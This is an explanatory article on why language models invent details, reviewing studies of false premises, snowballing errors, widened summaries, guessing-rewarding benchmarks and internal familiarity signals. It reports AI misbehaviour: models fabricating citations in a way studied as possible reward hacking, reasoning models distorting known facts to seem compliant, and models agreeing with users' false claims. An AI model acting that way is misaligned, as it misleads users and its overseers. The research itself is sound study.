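Arena reports that GPT-4o clearly pushed back on 12% of the questions and GPT-5.4 on 48%. The rate for Google's models rose from 15% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 48% with Gemini 3 Pro, then fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's rose from 43% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges, but bias from one judge couldn't produce a lead that large. Some of the remaining answers identified a problem with the question but tried to answer it anyway.

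Having models write out intermediate reasoning before answering did not reliably help, and it made several model families worse. Jung and Gonen found a similar weakness in the reasoning models they tested. These models were good at judging whether a term existed, but they often explained a made-up term when the question assumed it was real.

Their results also show a newer model doing much worse than its predecessor. When asked what an invented term meant, Gemma 2 9B failed 28% of the time and its successor, Gemma 3 12B, failed 87% of the time. Larger models weren't always better either. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 failed on 26% of these questions, and the 70-billion-parameter version failed on 51%. In the Lancet Digital Health study, by contrast, bigger models accepted less false advice. The two results are compatible, because a bigger model has more medical knowledge and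 can recognize more bad advice, but that knowledge doesn't include invented terms such as Clutterine.

Comparisons between tests are treacherous. GPT-4o took part in four of them, and its results range from excellent to dreadful.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-4o's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet Digital Health study | Accepting false advice when told to look for it | 10.6% |
| Allaf and Ozcan, clinical count | Content that could change a treatment | 13% |
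| Omar and colleagues | Treating a fake medical detail as real | 53% |
| BullshitBench | Not clearly rejecting a nonsense question | 88% |
| Allaf and Ozcan, full count | Any unsupported content, including citations | 96% |

A newer model that fails 40% of the time on one test therefore isn't necessarily better than an older one that fails 53% of the time on another. Comparing them requires the same questions and the same scoring. On the orthodontic questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had unsupported content in 73% of its answers and GPT-4o in 96%, mostly because of citations. Their rates of clinically consequential content were 10% and 13%, a difference too small to distinguish the models with only 100 questions. None of these tests includes a model released in the second half of 2026.

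### Do the traps exaggerate the problem?

Ordinary users rarely ask about made-up diseases, so a test full of them should produce more errors than everyday use does. Allaf and Ozcan accept this, describing their questions as a stress test and warning against reading the rates as everyday frequencies.

In their data, clinically consequential content appeared in 26.7% of answers to questions with a made-up detail and in 1.8% of answers to questions without one. The overall rate was 13% because 45% of the questions contained a made-up detail. If only one question in a hundred did, and the two rates stayed the same, the overall rate would be about 2%. The true rate in everyday use could be somewhat higher, because the coding rules looked for fabricated protocols only in answers to questions with a made-up detail.

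The objection is much weaker for citations, because the models often produced references that nobody could find even when the question contained no fake. Under the strict count, which leaves out failed database requests, 371 answers contained unsupported content. At most 225 of those were answers to questions with a fake, so at least 146 of the 275 answers to questions without one, or 53%, also had unsupported content.

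Omar and colleagues instead reply that false details also get into prompts by accident. Medical Economics lists typos, misheard symptoms and errors copied forward from earlier notes as examples. These surely happen, but the study doesn't measure how often, so it can't show how often models build on false details in everyday use. It does estimate what happens once a false detail is in the prompt. For someone who has read about a non-existent disease on an obscure web page and asks a chatbot about it, that estimate is the relevant figure, not an average over everybody's questions.

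Jung and Gonen argue that invented concepts are a good stand-in for rare real ones, which people do ask about. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and set of concepts, the abstention rate for invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with the rate for rare ones and at 0.322 with the rate for common ones. This is decent evidence that models treat invented and rare concepts alike. It doesn't show that models are wrong equally often about both, because a model may know the answer to a question about a rare disease but not to one about an invented disease.

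Web search also affects how often models build on a made-up detail, and most of these tests ran without it. Jung and Gonen noticed that the commercial versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude often abstained on the study's invented terms after a search, probably because it found nothing. They expect search to help less with rare terms, for which it does find something. A thinly sourced claim is like a rare term in this respect, since a search returns the one or two weak pages that make the claim, and the model can build on them.

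## What do models add, and why do the additions fit together?

When a model adds to a claim with little evidence behind it, it mostly adds what accounts of similar things usually contain. A description of a disease normally gives a cause, and a company profile normally names a chief executive, so a model that has only the name of a disease or company tends to fill in these details with typical values. The details fit together, even when they are all false, because the model produces each one from text that already contains the earlier ones.

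### Kinds of addition

Some additions explain why something happens. For example, a chatbot described the made-up Helkand Disease as genetic.

Other additions are numbers. In an example from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 was asked whether 9677 is a prime number. It answered that it isn't and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685, and 9677 is prime. The unsupported force values in the orthodontic audit are also additions of this kind.

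Models also make up names and dates. When asked who runs Dalete Systems, an invented company, one model answered "Golan Vekstein". *HalluEntity* (2025), a collection of biographies written by ChatGPT with every error marked, shows that ChatGPT got named things such as places and organizations wrong nearly twice as often as other words. People's names had the lowest error rate of any type of named thing, at 13.4%, probably because the prompt already included the name of the biography's subject.

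A model may also produce evidence for something it has just written. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) includes an example from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which was asked about an honour that a scientist had received from AAAI, an association of AI researchers. The model's written reasoning began with "maybe in 2005", cited the scientist's CV and a list of fellows on the association's website, and then said "I am fairly sure it's 2005". The answer was wrong. Invented citations in a finished answer also serve as evidence for what the model has written.

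Finally, a model can draw a broader conclusion than its source did, which is harder to notice because the summary may not contain a new fact. In one trial, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. That description leaves out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and it adds a claim of safety, which the trial's stated conclusion didn't mention.

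### How summaries widen a conclusion

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), the source of the dulaglutide example, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The texts were 200 abstracts, half from general science journals such as *Nature* and half from medical journals, and 100 full medical articles. A conclusion counted as generalized if it described a whole category without giving a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. With all models combined, the odds of a generalized conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts.

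Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with human summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts summarize new research for other doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts did not generalize significantly more than the articles themselves. This is a demanding comparison, though, because, as Peters and Chin-Yee point out, a specialist writing for specialists has less reason to exaggerate than a university press office.

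They also report that newer models tended to do worse. The fairest check uses 100 medical abstracts, which all ten models summarized in response to the same simple request. Twenty percent of the abstracts themselves had a generalized conclusion.

| Developer | Older models | Models tested in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 34%, GPT-4 Turbo 50% | ChatGPT-4o 65%, ChatGPT-4.5 41% |
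| Meta | LLaMA 2 70B 51% | LLaMA 3.3 70B 89% |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 19% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40% |
| DeepSeek | not tested | DeepSeek 46% |

LLaMA clearly got worse. OpenAI's models got worse up to ChatGPT-4o, then ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo. Peters and Chin-Yee treat Claude as the exception and recommend it because none of its versions differed significantly from the abstracts. But Claude's share doubled from the oldest version to the newest, so it followed the same trend from a lower starting point. The comparison between older and newer models is also imperfect, because the researchers used most of the newer ones through their websites and most of the older ones through a programming interface, where they could control the settings.

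Models were more likely to generalize a conclusion when told not to introduce any inaccuracies, with odds 1.9 times those under the simple request. DeepSeek's share of generalized conclusions on the medical abstracts rose from 46% to 87%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31% to 24%. The researchers suggest that the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this.

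The coding is strict about grammar, so these percentages are not rates of misleading summaries. An abstract about coffee says that caffeine "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats, and ChatGPT's summary says that it "does not significantly increase" them. The change of tense counts as an overgeneralization, though few readers would take away a different message. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader statements were justified, and some will be. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a later study of how people and models interpret such statements, notes that DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its interpretation with related findings and established knowledge. A statement that goes beyond one trial's results can be reasonable given ten other trials, but a user who asked for a summary of that one trial still gets the wrong idea of what it found.

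Other evidence suggests that models invent things outright much less often when the source already contains the details a summary needs. For *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of scientific papers and summaries, two annotators compared 223 model-written statements of papers' contributions with the papers. They judged 91.7% of the statements fully supported and the rest partly supported. A widened conclusion would probably count as partly supported, so this result doesn't contradict Peters and Chin-Yee.

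Human writers also add outside material to summaries, like the BBC journalists whose opening lines went beyond their articles. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people more often add it to give context, whereas models more often invent it.

### Which inventions do detectors miss?

A broad conclusion is easy to miss because it resembles the original, and invented mechanisms seem to be easy to miss for a similar reason. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a false one. The false answers fall into four categories, two of which are kinds of invention.

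False answers in the invented mechanisms category describe a wrong biological process. In the researchers' example, aspirin reduces inflammation by blocking calcium channels in immune cells. Aspirin works by blocking an enzyme, but other drugs do block calcium channels, so the claim sounds like pharmacology. The invented evidence category covers fake methods, statistics and clinical results. The example is a series of knee surgery trials using "gold-infused synthetic grafts", with a 99.7% success rate in 10,543 patients. The other two categories are answers that misread the question and answers that leave out essential details.

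Qwen2-7B, a small model used to judge the answers, missed 23% of those with invented evidence, 32% of those with invented mechanisms and 46% of incomplete answers, its worst category. Only about 50 of the 10,000 false answers had invented evidence, so the nine-point gap between evidence and mechanisms could be due to chance. Invented evidence added to a correct answer on purpose may also be easier to spot than the fake statistics a model would produce by accident.

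The collection doesn't measure how often models make these errors on their own, because its falsehoods are deliberate. The researchers gave another Qwen model the correct answer and told it to write a false one, then looked for versions that at least one of three other models, used as detectors, would mistake for true. The collection is more useful for studying what makes a falsehood convincing. False answers that fooled the detectors were slightly closer in meaning to the correct answer than the others were (an average similarity of 0.715, against 0.696).

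### How one accepted claim leads to the rest

Suppose a user asks what causes a bowel disease that appears on a single obscure web page. Both the question and the page are worded as if the disease exists. In the model's training data, questions about the cause of a disease are nearly always followed by answers that give one, because people mostly write about diseases that exist. The model is therefore likely to state a cause, most likely one that is common among bowel diseases.

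Suppose the model writes that the disease is genetic. The word "genetic" is now part of the text from which the model computes the next tokens. The model is then more likely to name a special diet than an antibiotic as the treatment, and more likely to give a low prevalence than a high one. The resulting cause, prevalence and treatment fit together. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes these links as learned associations between sequences of words, which a false premise can strengthen. It gives the example that mentioning *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" a more likely continuation.

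A detail can be likely if the disease exists and still be very unlikely to be true. Suppose, for example, that there is a 5% chance that the disease on the web page exists.

| Statement | Chance it is true if everything above it is true | Chance that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| The disease exists | 5% | 5% |
| It is rare | 80% | 4% |
| It is genetic | 75% | 3% |
| The treatment is a special diet | 70% | 2.1% |

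The last figure is 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.021. If the disease existed, each detail would be a sensible guess, and all three would be right 42% of the time. But each detail lowers the chance that the whole description is true, because it is one more thing that could be wrong.

As the model writes, the probabilities that matter are roughly those in the middle column, from the second row down. They measure how likely a statement is to be written, which is close to how likely it is to be true when most of what people write about diseases is correct. The 5% doesn't affect the answer unless the model itself writes that the disease might not be real, because the question and the page are already written as if it is.

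Adding an exact figure lowers the chance that the whole answer is true much more than adding a vague one. Suppose the answer also includes the claim that one person in 50,000 has the disease, and this claim has a 2% chance of being correct if everything else is. The chance that the whole answer is true then falls from 2.1% to about 0.04%. Readers may still find the more detailed answer more believable, a mistake that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

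That the details fit together is also no reason to trust them. Three sentences that a model generated from the same assumption will agree whether or not the assumption is true. Agreement between three doctors would be good evidence of a genetic bowel disease if they had never met and had each examined patients.

### Typical symptoms that no patient had

Medical records are a good test of this explanation, because a doctor can check whether a symptom is in the notes. In *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs*, Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues (2023) used two small models, Flan-T5 XXL and Mistral-Instruct, to search hospital notes for evidence of a suspected diagnosis. They first asked each model whether the patient had the condition or was at risk of it and, if it answered yes, asked it for the evidence. Radiologists checked 319 pieces of evidence against the notes and found that on average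 Flan-T5 had invented 9.4% of its evidence and Mistral-Instruct 4.9%.

Some of the invented details were ones a textbook would list. For a patient with suspected demyelination (damage to the insulation around nerve fibres), Flan-T5 added "axonal degeneration" and "numbness and tingling in the arms and legs". Both commonly occur with demyelination, but neither was in the notes. In another case, Mistral-Instruct added a history of the suspected condition as evidence for the diagnosis. Other inventions were vague, such as "a lot of medications" that can cause the suspected disease.

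In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the researchers took 40 notes and asked about conditions that the patients did not have. When they asked only whether the patient had the condition, both models correctly said no every time. When a single prompt asked for a yes or no and an explanation, Flan-T5 said no for only 7.5% of the notes and Mistral-Instruct for 27.9%. The notes were the same, so the change must come from the prompt. A likely reason is that people who ask for evidence of a disease usually have a patient who has it.

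Jung and Gonen found the same effect of wording when they tested models on made-up terms. Across six models, the average failure rate roughly doubled, from 16.2% for questions about whether a concept existed to 33.4% for questions about what it meant.

In the hospital notes, the models assigned clearly lower probabilities to the evidence they invented than to the evidence they found. A typical symptom that wasn't in the notes was likely enough for a model to write, but less likely than one that was. The difference was large enough to identify most of the inventions, though the radiologists found only a few to test this on.

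### Answers of the right type

*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the source of the Dalete Systems example, provides the most direct evidence on how models fill in missing details. The researchers invented companies, stars, buildings and other things, then asked four small open models 200 questions about each of 15 relations, such as the country a landmark is in. One answer placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States, and another placed the invented star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius.

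Lu and colleagues' explanation concerns how models store relations. A model represents each name as a long list of numbers. For some relations, such as the one between a landmark and its country, one fixed calculation can turn the numbers for any landmark into something close to the numbers for its country. Lu and colleagues call a relation linear to the extent that this works, and they measured linearity on real examples. If the calculation works for every real landmark, it should also produce something like a country for a landmark that doesn't exist. The model could then name a country without having any fact about the landmark.

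The more linear a relation was, the more often the models answered a question about an invented thing instead of declining. The correlation was between 0.58 and 0.84, depending on the model. In a second test, about real things, wrong answers to questions about more linear relations were more often of the right type, such as the wrong country when the question asked for a country. For example, a model was asked which company developed the iISO flash shoe, a fitting that attaches a flash to a camera. It answered Nike, which is a real company but makes footwear.

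The number of possible answers could explain part of the pattern more simply. There are only 88 constellations and about 200 countries, so a model can easily produce a plausible one, but the people who might run a company are too many to list. The researchers' checks suggest that linearity also matters, but with 15 relations its effect is hard to separate from that of the number of possible answers. They also told the models to answer with a single short phrase, which encourages a guess. They measured a correlation without changing anything inside the models, so they don't claim to have shown the cause.

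### Defending an early mistake

If a model builds on claims already presented as true in the text, it should also build on its own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2023 with ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given university, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. The questions take several steps to work out, but GPT-4 began its answer with yes or no 96% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98% of the time.

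ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 only 17%. The models then justified their wrong answers with false claims. For example, GPT-4 said that a senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, and gave John P. Hale as the senator. Asked in a new conversation whether Hale had gone there, GPT-4 said no and correctly answered that he went to Bowdoin. GPT-4 recognized 87% of its own false claims when it saw them separately, and ChatGPT recognized 67%. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. A lack of knowledge can't explain it, since the model could give the right information when it hadn't already made a mistake.

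The figures probably overstate how often snowballing happens in ordinary use. Every number in the set was prime, so a model inclined to say that large numbers aren't prime would get nearly everything wrong. Rejecting the false factors later was also always correct, so a model with a general tendency to say no would appear to recognize its mistakes. The senator example is more convincing, because GPT-4 also supplied the correct university. Telling the models to think step by step removed all the errors about senators and most of the others. However, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim.

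*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) argues that a model's mistakes about things it gets right under different wording need a separate name. It calls them "semantic illusions" and uses "confabulation" for filling a gap in knowledge. The same process seems to produce both. Once a model has written something false, it is likely to add details that support it, whether or not it could have given the true ones.

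In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had newer open models write longer factual answers and used Claude with web search to check each claim. One unsupported claim made another more likely, and the effect was stronger in a larger model. In the smallest Qwen3 model, 74% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about 80% of those that followed an unsupported one, a ratio of 1.08. In a model 13 times larger, the rate rose from 29% to about 50%, a ratio of 1.71.

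The title of that paper is misleading, because larger models were more reliable overall. On the same kind of question, the share of supported claims rose from 37% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% in the largest. Some of the clustering could also arise because neighbouring claims are often about the same obscure subject. To investigate the cause, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to adjust the choice of tokens after the first unsupported claim, and the rate of later unsupported claims fell by 35% to 74%. This makes snowballing a more plausible cause, but the test doesn't isolate it, since the stronger model's knowledge also affected what the weaker one wrote.

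An example in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) avoids that problem. The researchers altered the internal state of a tiny model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, to push its answer to a puzzle about three golfers from a correct "no" to "yes". The puzzle says that Mel finished above Ada, but the altered model wrote that this "means Ada finished above Mel" and concluded that Ada could have come first. The researchers hadn't pushed it towards that particular false statement, but the new answer needed it. This doesn't always happen, and a stronger push on a related model produced gibberish.

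Reasoning at length doesn't reliably stop models from making things up. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) found that when reasoning models were given requirements they couldn't meet, they changed facts they had shown they knew so that their answers seemed to comply.

In *PHRBench* (2026), the false statement comes from the prompt instead of the model. The benchmark has 460 questions in science and programming, each given with either a true passage or one of several passages with an error. Accuracy across 18 models was 7.7 percentage points lower on average with the false passages. GPT-5.2 lost the most, falling from 61.6% to 44.7%. Models seldom both corrected the error and reached the right answer. GPT-5.2's answers averaged 45 tokens, which leaves little room for a correction. The comparison is with a true passage rather than no passage, so some of the drop may come from losing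 helpful information.

### Are invented answers better stories?

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confabulation* that invented text resembles the stories people tell to make sense of incomplete information, and that it therefore has some value. They used software trained to recognize stories on Reddit to score answers from three collections of conversations, with 0 for no story and 1 for a clear one. Hallucinated answers scored higher than accurate ones in all three collections, for example 0.620 against 0.518 in FaithDial.

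This is weak evidence about language models, because people wrote the FaithDial answers. A second collection mixes answers by people with answers by old models such as GPT-2. Only the third, HaluEval, has hallucinations from ChatGPT throughout, and the gap there is tiny, 0.655 against 0.638. The link to coherence is even weaker. Answers that were more like stories got higher coherence scores, but a standard measure of how much one score explains the other was only 0.004. Invented details can fit together, as the golfer and senator examples show, but Sui and colleagues don't establish that invented answers are generally more coherent than true ones.

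### What would count against this explanation

The explanation would be wrong if the invented details were not typical. To test this, a researcher could make up 100 diseases whose names suggest different organs and ask a model about each one, then ask the same model, in separate conversations, for the usual causes and treatments of diseases of those organs. If the two sets of answers had little in common, or if the invented treatments stayed the same when the organ changed, models would not be filling slots with typical values. Lu and colleagues come closest to this test, but they checked whether an answer was of the right type, not whether it was the most common one. For example, "Golan Vekstein" is the right type of answer for a chief executive because it is a name, but it is not a common name.

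If the explanation is right, models should also add less when the source already fills the slots. The high support rates in *SciZoom* are consistent with this, but at first sight the widened conclusions that Peters and Chin-Yee found are not. The dulaglutide trial gave a dose and a period, but the model left them out and wrote a more typical sentence about a drug.

A model's prior can evidently override information in the prompt as well as fill gaps. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which would make sense for most trips that short, but the person needs the car there to wash it. In their main experiment, models had to choose between two similar scientists after reading a description with one fact that ruled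 out the wrong one. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, and many of the errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

However, if priors can both fill gaps and override what is there, we need a way to predict when each will happen. Otherwise, the explanation will fit any result. Hu and colleagues propose that the model follows whichever association was more frequent in training. Their mathematical proof assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two options, which is a large part of what they needed to prove.

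The evidence on temperature is mixed too. Temperature made little difference in Zhang and colleagues' study or in the Mount Sinai test with fake medical details, which is what completion from priors predicts. But in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. So at least some of the widening seems to come from randomly picking less likely words, which completion from priors doesn't explain.

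## Why does the model answer instead of saying it does not know?

A model could write "I don't know" instead of filling a gap with typical details. Researchers have three main explanations for why it fills the gap, each with some experimental support. First, developers score models in ways that reward guessing. Second, models have an internal signal for unfamiliar names, but it doesn't always lead them to decline. Third, users often word a question as if a claim were true, and models tend to accept the claim.

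### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring teaches models to bluff, just as exams with no penalty for mistakes teach students to bluff.

Suppose a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right. If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 points on average, and abstaining earns 0. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains on such questions.

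Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is how confident a model should be before it answers, and stating this rule in the question. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A guess with a 0.1 probability of being right then earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 points on average, so the model should abstain, which scores 0. In general, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but the later version in Nature has the right figure.

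Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade answers to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for an answer that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors, so a wrong answer could still score higher than "I don't know".

The Nature version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table's last two rows are scores per 100 questions, calculated from the percentages above them.

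| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% | 21.8% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% | 76.7% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% | 1.5% |
| Score with no penalty | 20.6 | 16.0 | 21.8 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −209.8 | −46.4 | −208.3 |

By the usual measure, o4-mini is the better model, although it makes almost four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. The last column shows that GPT-5-mini could also guess but usually didn't. When the prompt told it to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, but its share of correct answers rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the extra guesses were right, so the 10% in the example above is realistic.

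When Kalai and colleagues stated the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more often as the penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. They evidently overestimated their chances of being right, and a fairer scoring rule doesn't correct that by itself.

### Facts that appear only once

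Models would invent things even if nobody graded them. Developers first produce a base model, which only predicts text, and then use post-training to teach it to follow instructions and answer questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model will make false statements even if every sentence in its training data is true.

Their proof turns the model into a judge of whether statements are valid. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The researchers imagine testing this judge on a mixture of half true and half false statements, and show that

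model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − δ.

δ measures miscalibration, here the mismatch between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the training data. It should be small after ordinary training on text. For birthdays missing from the training data, the judge can do no better than chance, so its error rate is about 50%. The fraction is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The model's error rate is therefore close to 2 × 50% = 100%.

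A related result, which extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once matters because it is a good estimate of how many don't appear at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

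A claim on a single obscure web page is close to this kind of fact, so we would expect a base model to do badly on it. The result explains invented references less well, because models have often made up references even though other pages usually mention a published paper many times. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

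These limits apply to base models, and a later model can avoid them by declining to answer. OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, disputes the common belief that hallucinations are inevitable on these grounds.

### Does training on right answers remove "I don't know"?

The least certain part of the scoring argument is the claim that benchmark scoring affects how models behave. Companies use benchmarks to compare and select models, which is different from training on them. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) broadly accepts the argument, but points out that new scoring rules would affect training directly only where a benchmark is also used as training data.

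Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used right-or-wrong scoring to train four small Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 maths problems. The models received a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On three sets of unanswerable questions, the training cut some refusal rates by more than 80%. In nine of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the trained model declined to answer at most 2% of the questions.

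The habit of answering spread beyond maths to factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, which made up one of the sets. Another set contained maths problems with a necessary detail removed. In one, someone writes consecutive numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the question gives the average of the rest. Without the first number of the series, the problem has no single answer. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers, a figure not given in the problem, and answered 37.

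Rewarding answers for general quality can have a similar effect. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), training with scores from a general language-model judge raised the hallucination rate in long answers to 65.4%. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on human ratings also produces detailed fabrications by rewarding length and confidence, though its argument is theoretical.

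Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for this kind of incentive in models that companies had released. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while failing at what it is supposed to measure, and an invented citation looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 open models at different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Asking for citations made the post-trained models fabricate much more often and the base models less often, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points.

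These effects are large, but they don't show that the reward caused them. Before collecting any data, Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting, but the results didn't fit that prediction. A simpler explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions, so they produce references when asked for them. Naboulsi considers reward hacking possible but unproven, because proving it would require changing the reward during training. Shi and colleagues did train with a chosen reward, so their study is stronger evidence for the scoring explanation, although it used small models and mostly maths.

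Research on the internals of language models conflicts with the claim in *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) that a model has "no mechanism for detecting absence of grounding". The paper argues from this claim that rewarding abstention can't work. It also treats "I don't know" as just another phrase that a model learns to produce in certain contexts, which may be true.

### An internal signal for unknown names

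Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down the long lists of numbers inside a model into many simpler components called features. Each feature tends to become active for a particular kind of text.

The researchers asked Gemma about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if every answer was wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, and the same features showed this pattern in all four categories. For example, one unknown-name feature was active for the made-up player "Michael Joordan", the made-up film "20 Angry Men" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

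They then changed the strength of these features while the smaller chat model responded to 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined nearly every question when they strengthened the unknown-name feature, and far fewer than usual when they altered the model so it could not use that feature. It normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player, but invented an answer when they strengthened the known-name feature. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline a question about a famous player.

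These interventions show that the features affect whether the model declines, but they don't show that false familiarity is the usual cause of invented answers. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall. The changes were also about twice the size of the model's internal state at that point, and they had weaker effects in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

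The researchers found the features with autoencoders trained on the base model, but they also controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that the base model already had a signal for unfamiliar names and post-training connected it to declining to answer. *Incentives or Ontology?* is therefore too pessimistic, at least about names.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model declines to answer by default. Features that respond to known names suppress this default, which lets the model answer. The researchers suggest that many hallucinations occur when this suppression happens by mistake. A name could be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even though the model lacks the fact the user wants.

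A model can also be familiar with something and still be wrong about it. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a follow-up that tested several languages, found that the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when working in Arabic. Changing the familiarity features still had its usual effect, even though the model's knowledge was wrong.

This could help explain why models so often accepted the one invented detail in the Mount Sinai vignettes. The real medical terms around it are familiar, so they may have suppressed the refusal that the invented term would have triggered on its own. Nobody has yet shown this in the models Mount Sinai tested.

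### Questions that take the claim for granted

Someone who asks what causes a disease presupposes that the disease exists, and a model trained on human writing is likely to accept this, as a person normally would.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions*, Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi (2023) tested how much a question's presuppositions matter. For their dataset, UPHILL, they collected 1,945 health claims, most of which fact-checkers had rated, and worded each in five ways. The first is neutral and asks, for example, whether vegetarians are unaffected by COVID. In the second, the user leans towards believing the claim, and in the third, the user mentions having read a study about it. The fourth asks for a report validating the claim, and the fifth demands an article with evidence for "the fact that" it is true.

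The researchers also made up 166 claims, including one that a liquid-only diet helps with depression. The table shows how often models agreed with false and made-up claims in October 2023.

| Model | False claim, neutral question | False claim, demand for an article | Made-up claim, demand for an article |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 32% | 76% | not tested |
| ChatGPT | 26% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-4 | 28% | 60% | 84% |
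| Bing Copilot | 23% | 28% | 71% |

The last two wordings also ask the model to write something in support of the claim, so the presupposition alone does not explain the increase. ChatGPT's agreement with false claims rose from 26% for the neutral question to 32% when the user mentioned a study and 52% when the user asked for a report, so most of the increase came with the writing task. A model that writes a one-sided article on request may be following instructions without accepting the claim, but a reader of the article gets the same misinformation either way.

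InstructGPT was more sensitive to the presupposition itself. Its agreement with false claims rose from 32% to 53% when the user tentatively expressed belief in them. Agreement with true claims also rose, from 66% to 82%, so the user's opinion affected the answer whether or not that opinion was correct.

Bing Copilot, which could search the web, was the least affected by wording. Kaur and colleagues suggest that the web pages kept its answers consistent. The pages helped much less with the made-up claims, which no fact-checking site would have covered.

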